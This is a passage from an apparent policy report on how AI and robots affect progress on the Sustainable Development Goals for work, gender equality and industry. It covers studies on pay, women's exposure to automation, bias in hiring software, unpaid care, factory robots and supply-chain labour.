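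Most of the evidence so far suggests that AI has not changed pay. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, and 97.7% of the chatbot users they surveyed reported no effect on their own pay. In the American payrolls, base pay changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations. Those records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so some workers may have gained without the study detecting it.

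Edlich and Slok (2026) disagree in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo. They compare 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Claude. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations with high use, but no detectable effect on employment. The decline is 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners show no significant effect. If these findings are right, AI is already working against target 10.4.

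The wording leaves some doubt about whether the 6.7% refers to the level of wages or their growth. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. A loss that large makes sense only if wages are now several per cent lower than they would have been. If wage growth had slowed by 6.7%, for example from 2% to 1.87%, a worker on $60,000 would lose about $80 in the first year. A drop of several per cent in pay should have been visible in the ADP records, although those cover fewer low-paid sectors such as retail and restaurants. Until someone reconciles the two studies, the large wage losses remain a possibility that is too uncertain to base policy on.

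None of these studies measures a firm's output alongside its pay, so none can show how AI has affected the labour share. A change in the national labour share would not show this either, because it also depends on commodity prices, the mix of industries and workers' bargaining power.

### Tools that advise and tools that direct

Target 8.8 covers labour rights and safe workplaces, and working conditions depend heavily on who decides how to use a tool. Software advises when a worker can ignore its output without penalty, as when a chatbot suggests a better opening for a press release. It directs when its output sets her tasks, pace or performance rating, as when a program gives a warehouse picker 40 seconds to reach the next shelf. The warehouse program is an example of algorithmic management.

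Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish between technology that does a task and technology that helps a worker do it. That distinction is separate from how much control the worker has. A supermarket delivery driver who uses route-planning software still does all the driving, but the software can set every turn and every break.

The Danish surveys mostly cover tools that advise workers. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them, so many people evidently find them worth using. Users whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported greater benefits, including higher job satisfaction. Encouragement may not be the cause, because well-run firms may be more likely both to encourage chatbots and to have satisfied staff. The reports are still a good sign for autonomy, since the link between chatbots and moves into new occupations was strongest in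 IT support and clerical work, where people have more freedom to choose their tools.

These results should not be used to defend tools that direct workers. A financial adviser or customer support agent often has to work within a fixed IT system, and a worker who cannot switch a program off has no way of showing that she dislikes it. Algorithmic management was still limited in Europe when Eurofound surveyed workers. Where employers do use it, payroll and register data are little help in judging its effects because they record hours and pay, not stress, fatigue or how many decisions workers still make.

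Exposure scores don't measure working conditions either. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) combines such scores with Eurofound's survey of workers in 35 countries to study who uses generative AI. The paper gives everyone in the same broad occupation the same score. A legal assistant who occasionally consults a chatbot would therefore get the same score as one whose employer ranks her by how fast she accepts the chatbot's drafts, though their jobs may differ greatly under target 8.8.

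A tool that advises workers can also come to direct them, even if the software stays the same. If clerks who use a chatbot finish 46 letters a day instead of 40, their manager may make 46 the new minimum. A clerk who prefers to write her own letters must then work faster or risk a poor review. The 85% of Danish users who fill the time they save with other tasks may be doing more interesting work, or they may have more to do in the same hours. Researchers studying working conditions should therefore ask not only whether staff use AI, but also who sets the quota, whether workers can refuse the tool and what the employer does with the data.

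### Workers outside the data

The outcome studies cover people with formal jobs in two rich countries. The payroll data leave out informal workers such as street vendors, and the Danish survey covers eleven mostly white-collar occupations. The goals also apply to informal workers, who make up more than half of all workers worldwide.

Research on poorer countries consists largely of exposure estimates, and even these are hard to produce. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that researchers can use international skill surveys to adjust American estimates to local jobs, but only for 53 countries. The World Bank's surveys for developing countries date from the early 2010s, when far fewer people there had smartphones. Researchers have used statistical models to extend coverage to 103 countries, so the task data for many of them are themselves estimates.

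*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) summarises the figures for Latin America. Generative AI could influence 26% to 38% of jobs there, but only 2% to 5% face a serious risk of automation. Formal workers are much more exposed than informal ones. About 17 million jobs could become more productive with AI, but the workers in them lack adequate digital access, so their shortfall under target 8.2 comes from too little technology.

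Low exposure to AI doesn't protect informal workers from its indirect effects. If a bank in Lima replaces some of its clerks with software, a few of those clerks may start selling food or clothes on the street. Existing vendors would then earn less, even though their own exposure scores would be close to zero. In the theoretical model in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, the outcome depends on whether AI complements workers or replaces them. If it replaces formal workers, it could set back target 8.3, which aims to bring work into the formal economy.

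The table sets out the position for each target.

| Target | Direction of effect so far | Strength of the evidence | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2: productivity | Gains on particular tasks; unclear for output per worker | Good for tasks, weak for firms and countries | Informal businesses, workers without digital access |
| 8.3: formal employment | Unknown | Very weak: mainly theory and exposure estimates | Most informal workers |
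| 8.5: number of jobs | No widespread losses; fewer white-collar jobs in the US than past growth would suggest | Good for the overall trend, weak on AI's part in it | Informal workers, the self-employed, poorer countries |
| 8.5: pay | Little change in most studies; losses for low earners in one | Good for Denmark up to 2024, mixed for the US | Informal workers, the self-employed, poorer countries |
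| 8.5 and 8.6: young people | Less hiring in exposed occupations | Fairly good for the decline in the US, moderate for AI as a cause | Young people who have never had a formal job, poorer countries |
| 8.8: rights and safety | Some benefits from tools that advise; risks from tools that direct | Weak: mostly workers' own reports | Informal workers, who are also outside most labour inspection |
| 10.4: distribution | Negative if output rises and pay does not | Weak: pay and output seldom measured together | Informal workers, the self-employed, poorer countries |

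## Gender equality as a test

Suppose AI replaces 1,000 clerks and creates 1,000 jobs for technicians. Total employment stays the same, so a government could report no loss under target 8.5, even if most of the clerks were women and most of the technicians are men. Goal 5, on gender equality, gives an assessor a reason to compare job losses and gains by gender.

Goal 8 takes some account of sex. Target 8.5 covers decent work "for all women and men" and equal pay for work of equal value, and several Goal 8 statistics have separate figures for women and men. According to the UN Statistics Division, women's unemployment rate fell by 1 percentage point between 2015 and 2025, but the gap between women and men widened by 0.2 points. Young women are twice as likely as young men to be out of work, education and training. These figures describe women's position in the labour market, and Goal 5 adds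 some of the reasons for it, such as discriminatory laws, unpaid care and unequal access to technology.

### The targets and their indicators

The table's figure for unpaid care comes from *The Gender Snapshot 2025*, a report by UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality. The other figures come from the UN Statistics Division.

| Target | Indicator | Latest world figure |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1: end discrimination | Laws that promote and enforce equality | 56% of countries with data require equal pay for work of equal value |
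| 5.4: recognise and value unpaid care | Share of time spent on unpaid care and housework | Women do 2.5 times as many hours as men |
| 5.5: equal chances of leadership | Women's share of managerial jobs | 30.5% (2025) |
| 5.b: use technology to empower women | Mobile phone ownership | 78% of women and girls, 87% of men and boys (2025) |
| 8.5: equal pay | Average hourly earnings by sex | none |

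In target 5.b, governments treat technology as a remedy for gender inequality, much as they treat it in target 8.2 as a way to raise productivity. Neither target covers technology that sets women back, so an analyst assessing that has to use the targets on discrimination, care, leadership or pay.

Women's share of managerial jobs has risen by 3.6 percentage points since 2015. At that rate, parity is more than fifty years away. The ILO, which supplied the figure, cautions that it counts junior supervisors and chief executives alike.

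Equal pay for work of equal value is a broader promise than equal pay for the same job. It allows a payroll clerk to compare her pay with a technician's if their jobs demand similar skill and responsibility. Because the indicator tracks average earnings, a change in the mix of jobs can distort the pay gap. For example, a firm might have five female clerks on $15 an hour and five female managers on $30, while its men earn $30 on average. Women's average pay is $22.50, so the gap is 25%. If the firm lays off four of the clerks and uses software instead, women's average pay rises to $27.50 and the gap shrinks to about 8%, even though no woman has had a pay rise.

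### Occupational segregation

Women and men tend to do different jobs, and generative AI affects those jobs unequally. UN News reported in 2025 that 4.7% of women's jobs worldwide are in the ILO's highest category of exposure to generative AI, compared with 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, the share for women is 9.6%, nearly three times that for men.

*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a joint study by ILO and World Bank researchers, uses a broader measure that counts the top two of the index's four exposure levels, where the researchers see the greatest risk of automation.

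| Country income group | Women at risk of automation | Men at risk of automation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 17% | 11% |
| Upper-middle | 10% | 6% |
| Low | under 3% | under 3% |

The gap between women and men is wider in the highest exposure category alone because clerical jobs are concentrated there. AI can already do much of the data entry, scheduling and document formatting that these jobs involve, and women hold most of them. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 employed women are clerks, but only 60 of every 1,000 men. If half of all clerical jobs and 1% of other jobs are highly exposed, then 108 of the women and about 39 of the men have highly exposed jobs. The whole difference in this example comes from the larger share of women who are clerks.

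The ILO's index gives everyone in an occupation the same score, so it can only show differences between occupations. If a payroll office assigns routine entries to women and disputed cases to men, the women are more exposed to AI than the index suggests.

In a further research brief in March 2026, the ILO found that women were more exposed than men in 88% of the countries it analysed, and that in the Philippines more than 40% of women's jobs were exposed, according to Manila Bulletin's *ILO* (2026). The trade publication People Matters reports that the ILO classed about a fifth of occupations as female-dominated, another fifth as male-dominated and the rest as mixed. Generative AI could affect 29% of the female-dominated occupations and 16% of the male-dominated ones, but also 28% of the mixed ones, according to the news site 7news.

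Press reports emphasised that female-dominated occupations are almost twice as exposed as male-dominated ones. The gap mainly reflects the unusually low exposure of male-dominated occupations, many of which are manual. Female-dominated occupations are about as exposed as mixed ones. The stronger evidence that women face a particular risk is in the most exposed category, which includes secretaries, typists and payroll clerks.

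Laws contribute to this segregation. The UN Statistics Division found that 61 of 131 countries restrict women's access to some jobs, industries, tasks or working hours. Laws that keep women out of mines or off night shifts make them more dependent on the work still open to them, including office work.

Clerical work helped many women into employment in what are now rich countries. Despite the low figure for poor countries, Gmyrek and colleagues fear that AI could close this route there before many women have taken it, which they call a "white-collar bypass". Most of the few clerical workers in low-income countries have internet access, so poor connections would not protect their jobs. However, the researchers also caution that standard exposure scores, including those in their study, probably overstate the effect of AI in developing countries, because workers there do fewer analytical tasks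 than people with the same job title in rich countries.

Office clerks were among the Danish workers whose earnings showed no effect from chatbots up to late 2024. But according to UN News, ILO researchers warn that partial automation could leave clerks with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security. Counting how many clerks are employed would not reveal these changes.

### Hiring and evaluation software

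Software can also treat women and men differently within the same occupation. In an interview described in OHS Reps' *ILO Report*, Anam Butt, an ILO gender specialist and a co-author of the March brief, discusses how AI systems can reproduce existing biases.

One way this happens is through training data. Suppose an insurer trains a program to rank job applicants by showing it records of people the firm has hired and promoted. If the firm mostly promoted men who had never taken a career break, the program will learn that an unbroken career predicts success. Deleting applicants' names and sex won't necessarily help, because other details can act as proxies for sex. Career breaks, part-time work and attendance at a women's college may all carry much of the same information.

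An auditor can test a CV-screening program for gender bias by giving it pairs of CVs that differ in one detail. In a hypothetical audit, she changes only the names, and the program shortlists 30% of both the women and the men. She then adds an 18-month childcare break to some of the CVs, and the program shortlists only 21% of those. If 40% of the women who apply and 5% of the men have taken such a break, the program will shortlist 26.4% of women and about 29.6% of men, a gap that an audit testing only names would miss.

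Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one sex at a disadvantage. Only 44.3% of countries with data have a law against both direct and indirect discrimination, according to the UN Statistics Division. Elsewhere, if a hiring program rejects a woman because of a career break, she may have no clear legal claim, even if she can prove how the program works. Assessing the program against Target 5.1 therefore reveals a legal gap that counting jobs under Goal 8 would miss.

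Human recruiters may penalise the same career break, and they are harder to test than software because an auditor can't easily show one of them 1,000 pairs of CVs under identical conditions. Software could reduce discrimination if employers tested it thoroughly and corrected what they found, but an uncorrected fault affects applicants at every firm that buys the program.

Similar problems can arise after someone is hired. If a program ranks staff by how quickly they answer messages in the evening, it will rank people lower if they are putting children to bed. Managers who rely on that ranking for promotions would then set back progress toward target 5.5. The indicator might not show this setback, because a firm that makes women team leaders but never directors can still raise its share of female managers.

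### Phones, AI tools and technical jobs

Target 5.b assumes women can benefit from technology if they have access to it. UN Statistics Division figures show that women are about 10% less likely than men to own a phone, down from 12% in 2022. (The Division's heading gives 7%, which conflicts with its own figures.) In Central and Southern Asia, women are about 31% less likely to own one, which shuts many of them out of work found or done through an app.

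In Europe and Northern America, women and men are equally likely to own a phone, so the region has reached parity on this indicator. Yet the ILO found that gender gaps in exposure to generative AI are widest in Europe and Central Asia, partly because digital technology is widespread there. Owning a phone is a reasonable minimum for a market trader in Lahore, but it is almost no help in judging whether a receptionist in Lyon can use AI to her advantage.

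Use of AI has become more equal. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an American advocacy group, cites research on ChatGPT users whose names indicate their likely sex. Women made up 42% of these users between 2022 and 2024 and a slight majority by July 2025. These figures don't show how often people use the tool, or whether they use it for work. If an employer gives its engineers an advanced system and training but leaves its receptionists to try a free chatbot, women and men could use AI in equal numbers and still benefit very unequally.

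Women also remain under-represented in AI and in science and engineering jobs. People Matters reports that the ILO's brief lists this among the causes of unequal disruption. Training more women as programmers is an obvious response, and it might also mean that more hiring software is designed by people who have applied for jobs after a career break. But programming is a less dependable route to secure work than it used to be. Software developers are among the male-dominated occupations most exposed to AI, and American firms have been hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs.

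### Flexible work and the division of care

Unpaid care and lack of time keep 708 million women out of the labour market, according to UN Women's *Gender equality in 2025*. Digital work can bring some of them into it, as the increase in women at Tempo's home-based call centre suggests. *Digital Technology, Gender, and Structural Transformation*, a World Bank working paper by Lopez Acevedo and Robertson, also links digital technology and women's work to the easing of care constraints.

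A job that fits around childcare may not change who does the childcare. For example, in a couple that matches the worldwide ratio of women's to men's unpaid work, the man might have an eight-hour job and do 1.6 hours of unpaid work a day, while the woman has no job and does four hours. If she then finds an eight-hour job that she can do online, her working day goes from four hours to twelve, and his stays at 9.6. If he took over 1.2 hours of her unpaid work, each of them would work 10.8 hours.

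Under target 8.5, a woman's new job is a gain, and it gives her an income of her own. If she still spends four hours a day on unpaid work, the indicator for target 5.4 would not change, because it measures only unpaid time. Neither goal's indicators add paid and unpaid hours together, so they would not show that she now works twelve hours a day, eight of them paid.

Women earn 61% of men's hourly income when only paid work is counted, but 32% when unpaid work is included, according to *Women's share of labour income 'barely shifts' in 35 years*, a Global Government Forum article on the World Inequality Report.

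### The feminist critique of Goal 8

Rai, Brown and Ruwanpura (2019) argue in *SDG 8* that this omission is built into Goal 8. The goal relies on GDP, which leaves out unpaid work at home. GDP includes a nursery worker's wages but not a grandmother's unpaid care of the same child.

Critics of Goal 8 use the term social reproduction for work that includes bearing and caring for people, producing goods and services at home, volunteering and passing on a culture. Employers depend on this work because someone has to raise, feed and nurse the workforce. When it is paid, women do most of it, often on low wages and insecure terms. On this view, Goal 8 overlooks both the unpaid work and the reasons why the paid work has such poor pay and conditions.

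The paper's most useful concept for judging technology is depletion. People become depleted when caring for others takes more out of them than they get back in rest, money or help, to the point where it harms them. A woman who works twelve hours a day may damage her health, and her household and community may also suffer. Rai and her co-authors argue that paid work can make depletion worse unless someone else takes on part of the care. The growth in women's employment that Goal 8 encourages could then do harm that nobody records.

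On target 8.2, Rai and colleagues similarly point out that clothing firms can modernise and become more efficient without raising wages or allowing workers to organise. They see no reason to assume that women on the production line will benefit from an upgrade, and the same caution applies when a firm installs AI.

One response is to put a price on unpaid work. Statisticians can value it at what it would cost to hire someone (replacement value) or at what the carer could earn elsewhere (opportunity value). Twenty-eight hours of unpaid work a week is worth $336 at a replacement wage of $12 an hour, but $700 if the carer could earn $25 an hour. The second method values the same cooking more highly when a lawyer does it than when a cleaner does. Canada, South Africa and the UK have experimented with separate accounts for unpaid work alongside GDP. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that money captures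 the emotional side of care badly, but they think governments are more likely to notice work that has a price.

They also discuss three ways to reduce depletion:

- Mitigation means sharing the work or paying someone to help. An app that sends a cleaner to a manager's home might do this for the manager, but the cleaner may have to leave her own children with a relative.
- Replenishment means support from outside the household, such as public childcare. A later government can withdraw it.
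- Transformation means changing how society values and divides paid and unpaid work. It goes furthest and is the hardest to bring about.

### Whether anyone applies the targets together

Care has its own target, 5.4, and the Agenda calls the goals indivisible, so a defender of the goals can argue that Goal 8 doesn't need to repeat that target. Rai and colleagues regard target 5.4 as a success for campaigners, but they object that dividing development into separate goals lets governments pursue growth without addressing care. The dispute therefore depends on whether people who assess work actually use Goal 8 and target 5.4 together.

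Readers of the official 2026 progress reports on Goals 5 and 8 cannot compare women's pay with their hours of unpaid care, although data on both exist. The UN Statistics Division published its commentary on the two goals in separate documents. The Goal 5 document has a heading for unpaid care and the Goal 8 document has one for hourly earnings, but neither heading has any commentary under it.

UN Women comes closer in its discussion of Goal 8, where it lists unequal caring responsibilities alongside pay gaps and occupational segregation and warns that technology could add new pressures. This is the right combination of subjects, but the warning is general and does not assess any particular technology. The ILO's exposure figures cover a specific technology and separate women from men, but they contain no information about care.

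Research on remote work comes closest to applying the goals together. Novitz considers carers' access to jobs alongside productivity and labour rights, and the studies of Trip.com and Tempo provide figures on women's hiring and resignations. Those figures show whether carers get and keep jobs, but Target 5.4 also requires evidence of who does the housework afterwards.

Researchers could obtain that evidence fairly cheaply by asking agents and their partners, in a trial like the one at Tempo, to keep a diary of paid and unpaid hours for a week before the change and again six months later. If women's total hours rose and their partners' stayed the same, the new jobs would be progress under target 8.5 but not under target 5.4, which covers sharing care. Employers could respond by offering fathers the same flexibility, but they can't make up for a shortage of public nurseries, which governments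 would have to pay for. In 2025, 91% of countries told the UN that they had policies for gender equality, and 54% said they had funded them adequately.

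## Sustainable industry as a test

Under Goal 9, on industry, innovation and infrastructure, governments promised to raise industry's share of both employment and output significantly by 2030, and to double it in the least developed countries (target 9.2). Factories are a good place to test this promise because manufacturers have used robots for decades, and researchers know more about how automation changed factory work than about how generative AI is changing office work.

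### Output is up, the share of jobs is down

UN DESA's *Build resilient infrastructure, promote inclusive and sustainable industrialization and foster innovation* lists the goal's eight targets and their indicators. Besides 9.2, the targets that matter most for digital technology at work cover cleaner industry (9.4), research (9.5), technology in developing countries (9.b) and internet access (9.c). The world figures below come from the UN's *Industry, innovation and infrastructure*. Value added is what a firm's products sell for, minus the cost of the materials and services it buys.

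| Target | Indicator | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | Manufacturing value added, share of GDP | 15.6% | 15.6% (2025) |
| 9.2 | Manufacturing value added per person, at 2020 prices | $1,657 | $1,956 (2025) |
| 9.2 | Manufacturing's share of employment | 14.3% | 13.7% (2025) |
| 9.4 | CO2 emissions per unit of value added | not given | not given |
| 9.5 | Research and development, share of GDP | 1.71% | 1.92% (2023) |
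| 9.b | Medium- and high-tech share of manufacturing value added | 45.0% | 47.3% (2023) |
| 9.c | Population within reach of mobile broadband | not given | 96% (2025) |

Manufacturing value added per person is at a record high, but neither half of target 9.2 is on course, because manufacturing's share of GDP has stagnated and its share of jobs has fallen. Even with a smaller share of jobs, factories employed more people in 2025 than in 2015 if total employment grew by more than about 4.4% over the decade, as it almost certainly did.

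According to the summary of a UN (2026) expert meeting on Goal 9, the gap between output and jobs is a reason to doubt that industrial growth is inclusive. The UN Statistics Division lists automation among the causes, along with geopolitical tensions, sanctions and supply chain changes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

According to the ILO's sheet for the employment indicator, it measures how well manufacturing absorbs surplus workers from farming and other traditional sectors. The ILO expects manufacturing's share of employment to fall in developed countries as firms cut labour costs and invest in machines. Target 9.2 allows for this with the words "in line with national circumstances", so a rich country can lose factory jobs for decades without clearly failing the target.

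### One factory, two indicators

A small country has 40,000 workers, 6,000 of them in manufacturing. One factory employs 1,000 people and has a value added of $30 million a year. After it installs robots, its value added rises to $45 million and it needs only 700 workers. The other 300 find jobs in services, where each produces $25,000 a year, the average for the rest of the economy.

| | Before | After |
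|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | $150 million | $165 million |
| GDP | $1,000 million | $1,022.5 million |
| Manufacturing's share of GDP (9.2.1) | 15% | 16.1% |
| Manufacturing workers | 6,000 | 5,700 |
| Manufacturing's share of jobs (9.2.2) | 15% | 14.3% |

One indicator for target 9.2 improves and the other worsens, although nobody is unemployed and the country is richer. Value added per worker at the factory has risen from $30,000 to about $64,000, so the firm would have to more than double its original output to keep all 1,000 workers.

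Similarly, the UN Statistics Division reports that manufacturing value added per person in Central and Southern Asia rose by 41.6% between 2015 and 2024, while manufacturing's share of jobs fell by 1 percentage point. Services may have grown faster, so these figures don't establish that machines caused the fall. Another UN (2026) document on the goal names Asia and Oceania as the only regions where manufacturing's shares of GDP and employment both grew. The average for Asia as a whole evidently hides the fall in manufacturing's share of jobs in Central and Southern Asia.

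### Robots in American and German factories

Economists define an industrial robot narrowly, as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable machine that can do several kinds of task, such as welding and packing. Cranes and looms don't qualify. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) puts the number of these robots in use worldwide in 2024 at about 4.66 million.

The best-known estimate of their effect comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*. They compared American commuting zones, areas that approximate local labour markets, between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so the two economists estimated exposure from the local mix of industries:

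$$\text{exposure} = \sum_{\text{industries}} \text{share of local workers} \times \text{robots added per 1,000 workers nationally}$$

For example, suppose a fifth of a town's workers make cars. If the car industry has added 100 robots per 1,000 workers and no other local industry has added any, the town's exposure is 20. The method assumes that car plants automate to the same extent in every town.

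A slump in the American car industry could have led firms both to automate and to lay people off, which would make robots look more harmful than they were. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States, because adoption there was more likely to reflect advances in the technology. They also checked that the most exposed zones had not already been declining between 1970 and 1990.

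"Robots and Jobs" found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of a US commuting zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%. Other zones gained from cheaper goods, and after allowing for this, the national employment share fell by about 0.2 points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by about 0.42%. The national figures are less certain because they depend on a model of trade between zones. MIT Sloan put the total loss at about 400,000 jobs. Industries that adopted more robots also had higher value added and lower employment, which puts the two aims of target 9.2, raising industry's share of GDP and its share of employment, in conflict.

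*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the same approach to 402 local labour markets in Germany from 1994 to 2014. Germany added about 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers over that period, compared with about one in the United States between 1993 and 2007. Each additional robot in Germany was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs in other sectors, so there was no detectable effect on total employment. Most of the new jobs were in business services such as IT, cleaning and security.

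The two German effects are uncertain, because the factory losses and the service gains could each be due to chance once Dauth and colleagues allow for regions with similar industries tending to have similar fortunes. Some of the shift may also come from how jobs are classified. If a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, the same cleaner is counted under services instead of manufacturing, and the indicator for 9.2 falls. Dauth and colleagues consider it conceivable that automation has encouraged such outsourcing.

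About half of the decline in German manufacturing jobs came from reduced hiring of people who entered the labour market after 1994. American firms have likewise hired fewer young people for office jobs exposed to AI. German factory workers in exposed regions were more likely to stay at their original plant, and three-quarters of this effect came from people who changed occupations within the plant. Their new occupations tended to pay better and involve less routine work. But workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost earnings and did not easily recover.

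### Works councils and retraining

German employees can elect a works council, a body that has a say in how their employer organises work. The council can negotiate exceptions to a collective agreement to prevent mass layoffs. If dismissing a welder is slow and expensive, a firm has more reason to train her to maintain a robot.

Dauth and colleagues had no direct measure of works councils, so they used union membership in 1993 as a proxy for worker protection. In regions with above-average membership, the effect of robots on keeping workers at their plant was twice as large as elsewhere, and the loss of manufacturing jobs was about a third as large. These regions may also differ in other ways, and the estimates are so imprecise that both differences could be due to chance. Worker protection is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is modest.

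Works councils also cannot explain the whole difference from the United States. They may account for smaller losses in factories, but growth in services kept total employment stable in Germany, and a works council at a car plant doesn't decide how many people a security company hires. The gains in services came mainly from robots in the car industry. Germany exports many cars, so when robots lowered carmakers' costs, they could sell more and then needed more from local suppliers.

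Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) found in *Training or Retiring?* that exposure to robots also increased training in Germany, particularly in services, which robots affected only indirectly. In manufacturing, it increased early retirement, which shifts part of the cost of automation to the public pension system and doesn't show up in the unemployment rate.

Results from other countries also vary. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes a Japanese study by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, in which cheaper robots increased employment because the industries that bought them expanded. It warns against applying the American figures to other countries or to future humanoid robots, since the evidence is mostly about machines that repeat the same operations in a fixed setting. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability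 Insurance* (2026) reports that firms in France and Spain that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense. Looking only at the growing firms would therefore give too favourable a picture.

### Factories in poorer countries

Robots can also reduce employment in countries that have few robots themselves. Suppose a car part costs $10 to make in Ohio and $6 to make in Mexico and ship north. If robots cut the Ohio cost to $5, the manufacturer has a reason to bring production back, which economists call reshoring. Mexico would then lose output and jobs, which both count towards target 9.2, while Ohio would gain output but few jobs. Faber (2020) compared Mexican labour markets with different exposure to robots in American factories and found that these robots reduced employment in Mexico.

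The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, raises the same concern. Low wages have helped many developing countries attract factories, and labour-saving machines reduce that advantage. The size of this effect is still uncertain. Wages are only one factor in where companies build factories, and evidence from Mexico, which borders the United States, may not apply to Ethiopia or Bangladesh.

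New robots are going mainly to a few countries. Asia received 74% of the robots installed in 2024, Europe 16% and the Americas 9%, according to *The Agentic Economy*. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) reports from industry figures that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025 and the United States 38,400. But China had 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024, compared with 307 in the United States and 1,220 in South Korea.

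Research is also concentrated in a few companies and countries. UNCTAD found that 100 companies carry out over 40% of the world's business-funded research and development. About half have their headquarters in the United States, and China is the only developing country where any of them are based. Sub-Saharan Africa has 88 researchers per million people, while Europe and Northern America have 4,358. World averages for target 9.5 can therefore keep rising without much change in the countries that most need it.

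Access to mobile broadband is much more equal, although 5G networks reach about 84% of people in high-income countries and only 4% in low-income countries. To connect its machines, a factory needs reliable power, engineers and money besides a network. According to the UN Statistics Division, only 18.8% of small enterprises in the least developed countries have a loan or line of credit, compared with a world average of 32.7%.

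### Large firms, small firms and cleaner production

The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Industry 4.0* (2022) reports a survey of companies in China, Brazil and Germany by researchers in Potsdam. "Industry 4.0" means production in which machines, products and firms exchange data over networks. About 63% of German companies, 61% of Chinese companies and 46% of Brazilian companies had partly digitalised their collaboration with other firms. Brazil lagged noticeably, but the researchers found clearer gaps between sectors and between large and small companies than between the three countries. The gap is probably wider for the world's poorest countries, which the survey did not cover.

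Car companies were ahead in all three countries. They reported more often than other companies that digitalisation had left them with fewer partners but better cooperation. That may be good for productivity, but a small supplier that cannot afford the software could lose its main customer. Target 9.3 is about bringing small firms into supply chains, so the same investment in digitalisation could help with 9.b but set back 9.3.

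Digitalizing production doesn't automatically make it cleaner either. Only 9% of the German companies, 6% of the Chinese and 3% of the Brazilian had fully integrated production data into their environmental management. In *High Expectations, Uncertain Benefits* (2022), published by the Potsdam institute under its former name, IASS, Grischa Beier argues that companies also need regulation and incentives, including binding targets for saving energy and materials.

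The indicator for target 9.4 is a weak substitute for such targets. It divides emissions by value added, so if a factory emits 10% more CO2 while its value added grows by 20%, the indicator improves by about 8%. The same can happen worldwide. In 2025, CO2 emissions from fuel and industry reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes but grew more slowly than the economy.

### Mines, hardware and data centres

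Digital technology also depends on people who never use it at work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, which many laptop and phone batteries contain. Some of this cobalt comes from small mines where adults and children dig by hand. Novitz raised this problem in her assessment of remote work, and it applies to any employer that buys these devices.

The aim of Target 9.2 is to raise the share of "industry", a word that usually includes mining and construction. Its indicators cover only manufacturing, so they leave out much of this supply chain.

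| Stage | In the indicators for 9.2? | Other targets that apply |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cobalt | No, this is mining | 8.3 (informal work), 8.7 (child and forced labour), 8.8 (safety) |
| Refining metals, making chips, assembling computers | Yes | 8.7, 8.8 |
| Building a data centre | No, this is construction | 8.5 (jobs), 8.8 |
| Running a data centre | No, this is an information service | 8.5 |

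The employment indicator covers only people of working age, which is a second reason it leaves out a ten-year-old who washes ore. But if a refinery opens nearby and processes the ore, its value added counts as progress on 9.2 and could also count towards the aim in 9.b of adding value to raw materials domestically. Goal 9 could therefore show two improvements that depend on child labour, and only someone who also checked target 8.7 would find the problem.

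Even then, the figures would not connect the child to a buyer, because governments measure child labour where children live, mostly through household surveys. Those surveys don't include a bank in Frankfurt that orders 5,000 laptops. The bank could refuse to buy products that contain hand-dug cobalt, but families who depend on the mines would lose income. Paying for schools and safer work for adults would do more for targets 8.5 and 8.7 together, though it would cost the buyer more than changing supplier.

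Data centres raise a different problem, because most of the work may come before they open. Suppose one needs 1,500 builders for two years and then 100 staff for twenty. Construction would account for 3,000 of the 5,000 years of work, and a survey would count 1,500 jobs in the second year but only 100 in the fourth. Construction jobs may be well paid, but an electrician needs another project when this one ends. Data centre jobs are also unevenly spread, since most data centres are in the United States, according to UNCTAD.

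In the small country from the earlier example, before the factory automated, 1,500 new construction jobs would raise total employment from 40,000 to 41,500. Manufacturing's share would fall from 15% to 14.5%, even if no factory worker lost a job. A gain under target 8.5 would look like a setback under 9.2. Target 9.1 covers infrastructure, but its indicators measure access to rural roads and passenger and freight volumes, so they would not count a data centre either.

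Accidents on the building site would at least fall under target 8.8, if someone reported them. Conditions further back in the supply chain, such as in mines or in offices where people label training data, are harder to trace. An assessor would have to ask the data centre's owner where its servers came from, the manufacturer which refineries it used, and the refineries which mines supplied them. None of Goal 9's eight targets requires a company to have this information.

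## Platform work and the move to binding rules

A woman in Nairobi who labels training data may have no employer. A platform assigns her tasks, sets the terms on which clients pay her and can close her account. Under SDG targets 8.5 and 8.8, she should have decent work and labour rights, but she can't invoke either target against the platform. Researchers have scored individual platforms on decent work since 2018, and in June 2026 the ILO wrote much of the idea of decent work into a convention.

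Most platforms treat workers as self-employed, although software is often used to supervise them. According to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026), many platforms use automated systems to control pay, allocate tasks, monitor performance and suspend accounts. A delivery app might, for example, offer each order first to the nearby couriers with the highest acceptance rates. A courier who turned down four badly paid orders out of ten would drop down the list and wait longer, unpaid, for the next offer. If he then sped to make up the time, he would be putting himself at risk even though no manager had told him to hurry.

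### Fairwork's scores

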